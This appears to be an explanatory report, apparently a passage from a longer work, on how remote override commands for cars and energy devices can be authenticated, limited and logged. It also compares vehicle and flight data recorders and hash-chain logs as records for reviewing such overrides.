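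It would also help if each inverter waited a random time, up to ten minutes, before obeying a shut-off order. A false order to 10 GW of panels would then remove about 1 GW a minute, which would give operators time to react or cancel it. The delay would matter little in a genuine emergency, since AEMO's target is about an hour. It would have to be in a separate device that the manufacturer cannot update, or a harmful update could remove it.

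## How an override command can be authenticated and authorised

EFR's radio receivers acted on any correctly formatted command because the commands carried no proof of who had sent them. A command that keeps a stolen car from restarting needs that proof, because a forged one would strand the owner. The design below is one way to provide it.

Suppose a thief takes a car overnight and the owner reports the theft. The police want the car to stay where it is once the thief parks. Their stolen-vehicle desk sends this order through the carmaker's server and the mobile network:

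| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Sender | Northshire Police |
| Role | Stolen-vehicle desk |
| Target | One car's identification number |
| Action | Block the next start |
| Reason code | Reported stolen, report 4471 |
| Start and expiry | The car may accept the order from 09:00 to 10:00 today |
| End of the block | 09:00 in three days |
| Unique number | 82,915 |

The expiry time prevents a delayed order from taking effect after the facts have changed. The block also has an end time, so that a forgotten order does not permanently disable a car its owner has recovered.

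### The signature

A receiver can detect forged messages using a secret it shares with the sender. But if every car held the same police secret, a thief could take one car apart, read the secret and forge orders to all the others. Digital signatures avoid this by using two keys. The sender keeps a private key that creates signatures, and every car can hold the matching public key, which can only check them.

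Suppose the message is the number 4, the private key is 7, and the public key is the pair 3 and 33. The sender multiplies seven 4s together to get 16,384, divides by 33, and attaches the remainder, 16, as the signature. The car multiplies three 16s to get 4,096, divides by 33, and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to 5, the remainder would not match. An attacker could work out this private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11, so real keys of this type use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody is known to be able to split.

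A real order is longer than one digit, so the sender first reduces it to a fixed-length fingerprint, called a hash, and signs the hash. Changing any field of the order changes the hash.

The signature stops forged and altered orders, even from someone who has broken into the carmaker's server, because that server only relays orders. It does not stop someone who has stolen the private key or who uses a police computer that is already logged in.

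The immobiliser, the part of the car that blocks the starter, should check the signature itself. Lorch, Larraz and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*, point out that cars' internal networks have no built-in security, so an attacker who controls one computer can imitate another. If the modem alone checked the signature and then sent a plain "block" message to the immobiliser, a hacked entertainment system could send the same message. Figge et al. (2026) consider it inevitable that some component in a car will be compromised.

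### The certificate

A car stores one root key, which belongs to a certificate authority, because there are too many police forces for it to store each one's public key, and the forces change their keys. The authority signs a certificate for each sender, a short statement that a public key belongs to that sender, such as Northshire Police's stolen-vehicle desk, until a certain date. The police attach the certificate to the order. The car checks the certificate with the root key, then checks the order with the key in the certificate.

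Requiring a certificate from an authority stops an attacker who creates a pair of keys and claims to be the police, but it does not help if the authority gives an impostor a certificate.

If the police lose a key, the authority has to revoke its certificate. The usual method is a public list of revoked certificates, which gives each one's serial number and the time and reason it was revoked, as *An Enhanced Online Certificate Status Protocol for Public Key Infrastructure* (2024) explains. Such lists can grow long. *Communication-efficient Certificate Revocation Management for Advanced Metering Infrastructure and IoT* (2019) cites a chip fault that led to the revocation of more than 700,000 device certificates. At 40 bytes per certificate, the list would be 28 MB, which is large for electricity meters that share a slow network and have to check one another. The stolen-car design needs a much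 shorter list because cars check only senders, and there might be a few hundred senders.

Certificates that last one day would need no revocation list, but an outage at the certificate authority would block every genuine override command by the next day.

Revocation stops a stolen key only after somebody has noticed the theft and the car has received the new list. *RETINA* (2023), a design for managing trust in electricity grids, warns that abuse of revocation could deny service to legitimate users. For example, if an attacker revoked the police certificate, the police could not override any stolen car in the county. It seems sensible to let one person suspend a certificate for a day but require two to revoke it permanently.

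### Freshness

Suppose the owner gets the car back, and a prankster who recorded the police order sends it again. The signature and certificate are still valid, but after 10:00 the car rejects the replay because the order has expired. If the replay arrives before 10:00, the car rejects it because it has already used number 82,915. The car can delete that number at 10:00, so it never has to store numbers for long.

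A thief would have more use for a recorded release order, which they could replay to unblock the car after a second theft. Release orders therefore need numbers and expiry times too.

The expiry check needs a clock that an attacker cannot change. The car would accept expired orders if its clock were slow and reject valid ones if it were fast. Uptane, a framework for securing software updates in vehicles, advises against taking the time from GPS because attackers can forge civilian GPS signals. It recommends time messages that the car can verify.

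This check does not stop an attacker from blocking the order. If a thief wraps the modem's aerial in foil, the car will never receive it. A car that needed regular permission to keep running would stop when its signal was blocked, but it would also lock out its owner whenever the network failed, as happened to Porsche owners in Russia.

### Permission, safety and notice

The car now looks up what the sender may do. Its list might let a stolen-vehicle desk block and release the starter, let a workshop read the battery voltage, and let nobody stop a running engine. The car takes the sender's role from the certificate, so a workshop cannot gain police permissions by writing "police" in the role field. This check stops the technician at the van leasing company even if someone has misconfigured the company's own permissions, but it does not stop a person with the right role from sending a command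 for a bad reason.

Then the car checks whether it can carry out the order safely. If the engine is running, the car holds the order until the engine has been off for five minutes, so that a driver who stalls at a junction can start again. This stops an order from causing a crash, but it does not protect someone who has parked in a dangerous place. An emergency start function would also help a thief, so the block should at least leave the car's emergency call button working.

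The immobiliser stores the block in memory that survives a disconnected battery and returns a signed confirmation. The police then know that the starter is blocked, though a thief can still tow the car.

Finally, the dashboard displays who blocked the car, the stated reason and a number to call, and the owner gets the same message by phone. The notice makes secret misuse harder and saves the owner from paying a mechanic to look for a fault, as happened with the Polish trains. The thief also learns that the police are looking for the car, which seems an acceptable drawback.

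### When the wrong person has a valid key

An attacker who uses the real police key passes every check of identity and permission, so the remaining defence is to limit how much harm someone can do with one key.

The car could require two signatures, one from the police and one from the carmaker. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts are unrelated, the chance that both are stolen that year is one in 10,000. Uptane's guidance recommends that at least five of eight administrators sign for the most important keys, and explains that extra keys add no security when they are all on the same online server, because an intruder there can use them all. Signatures from two organisations are therefore safer than signatures from two employees of one organisation. The second approver also has to check each order, and people tend to stop checking after the first few hundred.

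Requiring two signatures also causes delays. If each organisation is unreachable 5% of the time, nearly 10% of orders will be delayed. Adding an independent theft register and accepting any two signatures out of three would cut that to 0.7%. The chance that an attacker steals enough keys would rise from 0.01% to 0.03%, which looks like a good trade.

Each order reaches only one car, but an intruder could sign a million orders. A car cannot detect how many others have received one, so any limit on the number has to apply where orders are signed. A separate signing device can count the cars and stop signing after 100 a day. An intruder would then need 137 years to block a fleet of five million. A limit in the ordinary server software would be weaker, since an intruder who controls the server can remove it, but even a server limit would have slowed the man accused of disabling cars in Austin.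 The limit will occasionally block legitimate orders, for instance if a gang steals 150 cars from a dealership, so a third signature could raise it for a day.

An override for a late payment can be delayed, unlike one for a stolen car, so the car could hold a lender's order for 48 hours and display it to the driver. This would give the driver time to object and the lender time to notice and cancel a batch of forged orders. The delay should depend on the sender's certificate, not the reason code, because otherwise an intruder in the lender's systems could avoid it by entering "stolen" as the reason.

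All these rules are software, so an update can change them. If the override is wired only to the starter motor, no update can make it cut a running engine. But this wiring also prevents the police from using the override to slow the car in a chase, and carmakers that offer this feature will not want to give it up.

The car can also refuse an order that conflicts with its own sensors. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the international rules on vehicle cybersecurity, suggests comparing data from several sources to detect manipulated readings. In the stolen-car design, the car would postpone the block if any one of the wheel sensors, the engine data or the satellite position showed movement. A thief could fake one of these readings, but with that much access to the car could probably bypass the immobiliser anyway.

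A car's sensors cannot help determine whether it has been stolen. The presence of the owner's key is not a sound reason to refuse an override command, because a robber may have taken it from the owner.

### Vehicle updates: Uptane

Uptane covers software updates, not stop orders, but an update could add a stop order, as with the Oslo buses. Its central idea is a form of two-party approval. One server, the image repository, holds the approved programs, which people sign mostly with keys kept offline. The other, the director, automatically chooses which program each car should install. A car's main computer installs a program only if it has signed approval from both. According to the Uptane standard, the signed files also have version numbers and expiry dates, and should list the hardware that each program fits, so a computer can refuse an old or unsuitable program even if an intruder controls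 the director.

Many of a car's smaller computers are too weak to run all these checks, so they verify only the director's signature. An attacker who has the director's key and access to the car's internal network can install malicious software on them. These computers also have no truly secure way to cancel a stolen key.

The Uptane standard does not cover malicious code that someone adds to a program before its maker signs it. If a manufacturer wrote a lock like the ones in the Polish trains, Uptane would deliver it intact. *Contextualizing Security and Privacy of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2024) reports that Uptane's adoption has grown since 2016 and that extensions such as in-toto now check the supply chain. These extensions can show which steps produced a program, but not whether its purpose is legitimate.

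Lorch and colleagues built a mathematical model of Uptane 2.1 and tested eight security properties against nine kinds of attacker. They focused on the weaker computers. Their software reached a result for 69 of the 72 combinations. It found the five weaknesses researchers already knew about and six new ones, which the standards body acknowledged.

An attacker inside the car's network can block the messages that carry the current time and keep replaying old update instructions. The instructions never seem to expire, so the car keeps its old software and any known flaws in it. Lorch and colleagues found that the documents did not settle what a computer should do without a trusted time. Under one passage in the guidance, the main computer should carry on, but under another, every computer should skip to the final step and report the error.

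Leaving out a check can be just as harmful. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes tests by Kirk and colleagues in which such attacks became possible once an implementation omitted defences like the expiry check. The paper also analyses a different update system, UniSUF, and proves that its design keeps secrets and rejects forgeries and replays. The proof assumes that the root certificate is trustworthy, and it does not cover the code that a carmaker would write from the design.

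### The United Nations regulations

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to consider threats including insider abuse and the manipulation of remote immobilisers. Where these risks are relevant, the car must verify that messages are authentic and unaltered, and the carmaker must protect its cryptographic keys, control remote access and give staff no more access than they need.

These requirements are sound but general. The regulation does not specify who may order a car not to start, whether a second person must approve the order, or whether anyone must tell the driver. A carmaker might satisfy it with a system that lets one employee keep any car from starting, provided the approval authority accepts the other controls.

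Enforcement also has a weakness, because the authority that certifies a carmaker's security management may not be the one that approves its cars. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany reported a case in which this split caused problems and, in March 2026, proposed that one authority do both. The British delegation replied that this would have huge consequences for carmakers that work with several authorities.

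UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates. According to a summary by Intecs Solutions (2021), its main requirements are that the car protect the authenticity of updates, start an update only with enough power, recover if the update fails, and inform the user. Informing users is a weaker requirement than asking for their consent. After a failed update, the car must be in a "safe state", which the regulation's text defines as a mode without unreasonable risk. A parked car that will not start could meet that definition even if its owner is stranded.

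### Energy devices

IEEE 2030.5 is a standard for controlling equipment such as solar inverters and car chargers. It encrypts the connection and uses certificates to identify devices, but the certificates last for the device's life, and nobody can update or revoke them, according to *Securing the Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure* (2021). *Fostering Trust in Smart Inverters* (2024) adds that a device's identity is derived from the certificate its manufacturer issued, and that the standard does not specify how to manage keys. A grid operator can remove a compromised inverter from its own list, but giving the inverter a new certificate also gives it a new identity. The 2024 paper proposes identities that stay the same when keys change and that others can still verify if the manufacturer goes out of business.

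OpenADR, the most common standard for automated demand response, also requires encrypted connections and certificates. These protect a command in transit, but not the computers at either end. *Causative Cyberattacks on Online Learning-based Automated Demand Response Systems* (2023) warns that smart meters and building control systems are vulnerable because people can physically access them and a malicious appliance may share their network. It also notes that such attacks had not happened at scale.

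Signing a command authenticates it more strongly than encrypting the connection that carries it. If a utility's command passes through an inverter maker's server over an encrypted connection, the inverter can verify only that the command came from that server, so whoever controls the server can send any command. If the utility signs the command and the inverter checks the signature, the server can still delay or drop the command but can't forge one.

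Germany's smart-meter gateways use the strictest of these schemes. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) holds the root certificate, according to its *Smart Metering PKI Root CA*. The security company secunet says that authorities below BSI issue certificates to energy suppliers, network operators and the gateways. Both ends of a connection prove their identity, and the gateway signs its data before sending it. The scheme can cancel a lost key through block lists, and BSI's *TR-03109-4* specifies their format.

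Telekom Security registers gateway manufacturers, gateway administrators and outside market participants separately, according to its *Energy.ID Onboarding* (2025). Administrators must hold a recognised security certification to take part, according to BSI. EFR, the radio-control company, now has its own gateway, which passed a security evaluation in February 2025, according to the certificate database sec-certs.

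A certificate can prove that a command to turn down a heat pump came from the local network operator, but not that the local network is overloaded, which is the only lawful reason for the command. The control unit in the home could still enforce another part of the law by refusing any command that leaves the heat pump less than 4.2 kW.

### Choosing fail states and expiry times

Some rules for fail states follow from the cases in earlier sections:

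1. Silence is not an order. A device that has lost its connection should not treat the loss as evidence against its user, as Intoxalock's interlocks in effect did.
2. A moving machine keeps moving safely. An order to immobilise it waits until it has stopped.
3. When a check fails, the machine does whatever would be less harmful if the check were wrong. A car ignores an unverified order to block its starter, while a train stops for an unverified alarm.
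4. Every block ends by itself, and extending it takes a new order.
5. Releasing the machine works without a network.

The police could release a blocked car over the phone. The car would display a random eight-digit number, which the owner reads out to the police. They combine it with a secret shared only with that car and read back a six-digit answer for the owner to enter. A thief would have a one in a million chance of guessing the answer on each attempt, and the car could allow only five attempts a day. A thief could also phone, so the police have to check the caller's identity before giving the answer.

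An override order should expire before the facts behind it are likely to change. A police order that stayed valid for a month could reach a car in an underground garage three weeks after the owner had recovered it. An order that lasts an hour avoids this, but may expire before the car has a signal. To solve this, the police server can issue a new order every half hour while the theft report stays open. Once the police close the report, every outstanding order expires within the hour.

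Frequent renewal requires the signing keys to be online, where intruders can reach them. Uptane accepts this compromise for files that change often, which in its guidance expire after about a day and are signed with online keys. The file that establishes all the other keys can last a year and is signed with offline keys. The stolen-car design could also use online keys to renew an order, but only after people at two organisations had approved it.

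### What it costs over twenty years

A car may be on the road for twenty years. A key with a 1% chance of leaking each year has an 18% chance of leaking in that time, so the carmaker has to be able to replace it. The carmaker can sign each new root key with the previous one, and a car that has been offline for three years can then verify the missed changes in order.

That method fails once an attacker has the old key, because the attacker can sign a replacement too. Uptane's guidance recommends bringing the affected vehicles to a dealership, partly because it is hard to be sure that a compromised computer can be updated securely by remote means. Doing this for a million cars at $100 each would cost $100 million.

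UN Regulation No. 155 requires security management to continue until no vehicle of the type remains in operation, but a bankrupt carmaker may close before then. The remote block should therefore switch off automatically when the last root key expires, and the car should keep working without it.

Repairs can also look like attacks, because a new immobiliser has a new key. Uptane's guidance suggests that authorised mechanics report the change by phone or through a website. Letting the car report it automatically would be quicker but could hide a real attack. Whoever decides which mechanics are authorised also gains power over the repair market, and independent workshops have good reason to fear that power. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699* (2026) now sets procedures for secure access to cars' diagnostic systems, so in Europe the manufacturer does not decide alone which mechanics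 are authorised.

Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but finding a second approver may take minutes. Each check also rejects some genuine orders. If six checks each wrongly reject 1%, about 6% of genuine orders will fail. That failure rate is tolerable for a stolen car, since the police can try again, but far too high for a railway alarm.

### A valid order for the wrong purpose

A police officer who wants to strand a former partner could file a false theft report. The stolen-vehicle desk would then send an order to immobilise the car, with a valid certificate, a previously unused number and an accurate report number. The carmaker's approver would look up the report, find it and sign. The order would pass these checks even though the car was not stolen, because the reason code proves only that somebody entered it.

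The designers could require the registered owner to confirm the theft through an app before anyone can sign the command. That would stop this officer, but it would fail an owner whose phone was in the stolen car, and it would not help the BMW driver whose former husband still had access to the app. Requiring more evidence from more people makes a lie harder to sustain, but any of them may be lying or mistaken.

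A second approver does not help when both organisations are willing to sign the same improper order. For example, a government might order every car in one district to stay parked on the day of a demonstration, under a law that allows such orders for "public security". The ministry would sign with its genuine key, the carmaker would sign because the law obliges it to, and each car could verify both signatures. A court would have to decide whether the demonstration threatened anyone's security, and it would need to know what the ministry ordered, when, and on what grounds.

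## How overrides are recorded and reviewed

A court can review the ministry's order to keep cars parked only if somebody kept a record of it. Smaller disputes need records too. Suppose the leasing company blocks the bakery's van when a payment is 12 days late, although the lease allows this only after thirty. To challenge the block, the baker needs a record like this:

| What to record | Example | What it helps to settle |
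|---|---|---|
| The user's command | The driver turned the key at 06:10 | Whether the machine overrode anyone |
| The machine's action | The starter stayed blocked | How far the override went |
| The evidence, including sensor data | Payment 12 days late; van parked, engine off | Whether there was a good reason |
| Software version and settings | Version 8.2, 30-day minimum | Whether the machine followed its own rules |
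| Who ordered it, under what authority | Head of collections, under the lease | Who is responsible |
| Any attempt to cancel | The driver requested an emergency start at 06:12, and the van refused | Whether the counter-override worked |

The record should include the software version, because an update can change the machine before anyone inspects it. On the Polish trains, an update removed a hidden way to release a lock, so someone who examined only the newest version would have missed it. The record should also include orders the machine refused, since a burst of them may be the first sign of an attempted capture.

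### Event data recorders in cars

Nearly all new cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The US rules, in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), require a recording when the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, or when an airbag goes off. The recorder then saves the previous five seconds of data, sampled twice a second, on the car's speed, the accelerator position and whether the brake pedal was pressed. If neither event happens, it keeps overwriting its temporary memory.

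Braking alone cannot trigger a recording, because the threshold is a speed change of 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. That is a deceleration of about 15 m/s², and good brakes on a dry road reach about 9 m/s². A car that brakes hard in response to a shadow and hits nothing therefore need not keep any record of it. The recorder also saves nothing when a lender blocks the starter of a parked car.

Even after a crash, the data required in the US don't show whether the car braked by itself. The brake entry shows only whether the driver pressed the pedal. If the car slowed sharply while the pedal wasn't pressed, an investigator can guess that it braked automatically. The accelerator reading is more useful because it can show that the driver tried to cancel the braking.

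Newer US recorders will save 20 seconds of pre-crash data, with ten readings a second. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) phases this in, starting with 25% of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped cars built from September 2028 and reaching all of them in September 2031. Five-second recordings had captured less than 1% of the total time of events at intersections. The rule still does not require cars to have a recorder, and carmakers had warned that an earlier deadline might lead them to disable some. NHTSA puts the cost of the upgrade at $0.87 to $2.20 per car. Adding an entry for automatic braking would presumably cost very little more.

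UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), an international standard, requires a car's event data recorder to show whether emergency braking was warning the driver, braking, faulty, off or inactive. It also covers cruise control and automatic steering. The recorder samples these systems only twice a second, so it could miss a very short activation. The regulation excludes the car's location, the driver's identity, and the date and time of the event from the record.

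Since July 2022, new types of car and van in the European Union have needed a recorder that meets this standard, and since July 2024 all new cars and vans have needed one, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022). The manufacturer must protect the data against manipulation and keep them separate from anything that identifies a person. Investigators cannot read the data wirelessly.

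An August 2026 draft, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R160* (2026), would require the recorder to save data whenever the car commands emergency braking, even without a crash. This would provide the kind of evidence missing from the hundreds of French complaints about false activations. The recorder would also save the time to collision, which comes close to explaining why the car braked. Countries could refuse new approvals under the older rules from September 2031.

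The draft may change. When experts discussed the planned amendments in April 2026, the British expert asked for more research and a longer transition, and the American expert supported sending them back to the working group, GlobalAutoRegs reports. The current regulation requires space for only three events, and new events can overwrite old ones unless, for example, an airbag went off. If the amendments keep that minimum, a car that brakes for shadows four times in a week could erase the first recording before its owner complains.

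### Who was driving

An investigator also has to know whether the person or the machine was in control of an automated car. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) records this in time-stamped entries. According to TRL, a British transport research company, the entries show whether the automated system was driving, whether it prompted the person to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre.

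On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle forum adopted rules that include such a system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) circulated the regulation, still a draft, to member countries on 30 July. It will bind only countries that have not objected or opted out.

An April correction to the draft, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it. Images would help a great deal in judging an override because they may show whether the object ahead was a child or a shadow. In cars with manual controls, the accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would let people see on the car's own display when the automation was switched on and off. Data protection rules may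 limit who sees the exact times.

The United States has no such requirement. An IEEE engineering group asked NHTSA to add one, along with digital keys to stop people from deleting or copying crash data through the car's diagnostic port. The agency replied that the request went beyond its proposal. If the United States votes for the global version of the rules, NHTSA will have to start a separate process to consider them.

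### Flight recorders

An airliner's flight data recorder stores measurements such as control positions and sensor readings. These records let investigators compare each nose-down command from MCAS with the captain's attempts to trim the nose back up. A separate voice recorder stores speech, radio messages and warning sounds in the cockpit.

Cockpit voice recorders used to keep only the last two hours. In July 2017, an Air Canada crew in San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway and flew over two aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the crew's conversation. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) cites 14 cases of overwritten recordings from 2003 to 2018 and at least 14 since. It requires 25 hours of recording on airliners built since 16 May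 2025. For other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, the requirement starts in February 2027, or in February 2029 for lighter ones.

The table shows how the four kinds of recorder compare.

| | US car recorder | UN car recorder | Automated-driving storage | Flight recorders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's command | Pedals | Pedals and steering | Switching automation on or off | Yes |
| Machine's action | Only its effect on speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
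| Evidence for the override | No | No, but drafted | Images | Sensor readings |
| Software version | No | No | Required by an older UN rule on lane keeping | Not usually |
| Who ordered it from outside | No | No | Not among its main entries | Only if the order came by voice |
| Attempt to cancel | Accelerator only | Pedals and steering | Taking back control | Yes |

Regulators designed these recorders to explain crashes, so they are worst at recording remote orders. When a lender remotely blocks a car's starter, the only record of who ordered it may be on the lender's own server.

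### A log that shows changes

A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. One common design is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash depends on that entry and the previous hash. The bakery van's log has three entries, and for simplicity each hash uses only one number from its entry. The rule is to add that number to the previous hash, multiply by 7 and keep the last two digits.

| Entry | Number | Original hash | Hash if 12 becomes 30 |
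|---|---|---|---|
| Order to block the starter, payment 12 days late | 12 | 84 | 10 |
| Driver turns the key at 06:10, starter blocked | 610 | 58 | 40 |
| Driver requests an emergency start at 06:12, van refuses | 612 | 90 | 64 |

The first hash is 12 × 7 = 84. For the second, 84 + 610 = 694, and 694 × 7 = 4,858, which leaves 58.

If the leasing company later changes 12 days to 30, the first entry gives a hash of 10, but the log still has 84. If the company replaces the 84 with 10, the second hash no longer matches. To hide the change, it has to recalculate every later hash, which changes the last one from 90 to 64.

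A two-digit hash is too short for a real log, because changing 12 to 112 would leave the hash at 84. Real hashes are so long that there is no known practical way to find two entries with the same hash.

### Why someone else needs a copy

A computer can recalculate a whole chain in moments, so if the leasing company has the only copy, it can change the 12, recalculate everything and give the court a consistent log. The chain reveals the change only if somebody outside the company already has the original final hash, 90.

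The van could send its latest hash to the baker's phone and to a regulator every night. The company could then rewrite only the entries made since the last copy. The recipients would not need to see the entries. Someone could still work out a simple entry from its hash by trying every number of days until one fits, so a real log adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

Outside copies also protect the company. If an independent body had held earlier hashes of a train recorder's data when Newag alleged tampering with the recorder, it could have checked whether anyone had changed the data.

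A dishonest company might send one hash of its override log to a driver and a different one to the regulator. A public log prevents this if everyone can see the same latest hash and compare it with the one they received. Web browsers already rely on public logs to expose website certificates that an authority should not have issued. These logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so a driver needs only about twenty hashes to check that a log of a million entries includes a particular one.

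The van could also refuse a lender's order unless the order came with proof that it was in the public log. Lenders could then no longer block a vehicle in secret. If the log went offline, lenders would have to wait. That delay is tolerable for a debt but not for a railway alarm, which should never depend on such a check.

### What a log misses

A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the van's software blocks the starter without making an entry, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Numbering the entries exposes any that are later removed from the middle, but not events that were never entered. Requiring proof that an order is in the log closes much of this gap for remote orders, but it doesn't help with on-board overrides, because the software that overrides the user also controls what is logged.

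A log also preserves false entries. A hash chain on the Polish trains would have preserved the false report of a failed compressor. The researchers exposed the locks by comparing the software and stored values of different trains, and they would have needed to do so even with a log.

Independent measurements can catch some of what a log leaves out. A counter in the van's starter circuit, which no software update could change, could record each time the driver turned the key and no current reached the starter. If the counter shows nine failed starts and the log has explanations for only seven, somebody should investigate the other two, which might have been caused by secret blocks or just a loose wire. Records from other systems can also help, as when Taiwan's police used radio logs and surveillance cameras to trace the false railway alarm.

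### Notice and appeal

Users can't ask for a record of an override they don't know about, so they need a notice like the one in the stolen-car design. The notice should also state when the override ends and how to object. After automatic braking, the car could offer to save the recording once the driver has parked. Without such an offer, most drivers would not think to save it until the recorder had overwritten the data.

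Someone other than the person who ordered the override should decide the appeal promptly, within hours for a blocked car. When a lender has blocked the car, one workable rule would end the block if the lender cannot produce a complete record by the deadline. This would give lenders a strong reason to keep good logs. The same rule would be dangerous for an alcohol interlock, where a lost record should lead to a new breath test.

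### Reports to regulators and access for researchers

Individual appeals may not reveal a fault that affects thousands of machines. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, but the order does not cover needless braking without a crash or a wrongly blocked starter. The new UN rules go further for automated cars by requiring manufacturers to continuously monitor and report how the cars perform on the road, according to UN News (2026).

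Regulators could learn a lot from how often drivers cancel automatic interventions. If drivers cancel 40% of automatic brakings in one model and 5% in another, the first model probably brakes too often for things that aren't hazards, such as shadows. Manufacturers could report these rates without identifying any driver, and regulators would depend less on complaints, few of which reached NHTSA directly in the Tesla case.

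Outside researchers can check whether the software does what its maker reports, but they risk lawsuits and legal threats, as those who studied Newag's trains and EFR's radio network found. US copyright law generally forbids bypassing digital locks on software. It has exemptions for good-faith security research and vehicle repair, which must be renewed every three years, but people covered by them can still face other claims, such as breach of contract.

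Manufacturers reasonably worry that published flaws will help attackers, especially when replacing the equipment takes years. A law could address this by protecting researchers who have the owner's permission, test where they cannot endanger anyone, and give the manufacturer a set period to fix the flaw before they publish. The time limit is essential because a manufacturer that could delay publication indefinitely would have little reason to fix anything.

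### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, an association of European leasing companies.

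The Act will be of limited help with machine overrides. It mostly leaves cars, aircraft and trains to their own safety laws, though the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under those laws. It does cover AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so it could apply to a system that decides when to turn down heat pumps. A fixed rule like the trains' date lock probably does not count as AI.

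Its logging article also does not require a hash chain or a copy outside the company. Six months is a short time to keep logs when a serious dispute can last for years. The dispute over the Polish trains took more than two years to reach its first court hearing. A better rule would forbid deleting a log once someone has objected to the override.

### Privacy and cost

Detailed records can hurt the people they are meant to protect. Logs from alcohol interlocks and starter-interrupt devices can reveal when someone had been drinking or was short of money. In the United States, the data in a car's recorder belong to the owner or lessee, and others may read them only under specific legal exceptions. Pilot unions object to longer cockpit recordings. According to Air Data News' *FAA mandates 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on new aircraft*, the FAA replied that existing rules limit the use of recordings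 to safety investigations, but acknowledged concerns about their use after they are returned to airlines.

CLEPA, the trade association for European car parts makers, also warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing non-essential data would inflate cloud costs and complicate vehicle design. This is a fair objection to recording everything, but judging an override requires only data from the moments around it. A car that drives 300 hours a year and saves 30 seconds for each of ten overrides keeps five minutes of data, or 1/3,600 of its driving time. That data can stay in the car, with only the hashes sent elsewhere.

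The UN recorder doesn't store the date or time, which protects drivers but makes it hard to connect sudden braking with an update installed the night before. It would be better to store both in encrypted form and let the owner or a court unlock them. Owners could still destroy recordings that counted against them, but the hashes held elsewhere would show that recordings were missing.

Companies and public bodies that order overrides have a much weaker claim to privacy than drivers do. A borrower may not want neighbours to know about a missed payment, but the lender has no comparable reason to keep the borrower from learning who blocked the car. Police may sometimes need to delay notice of an override to avoid warning a suspect. A judge should approve the delay and set an end date, and the order should go into the log at once.
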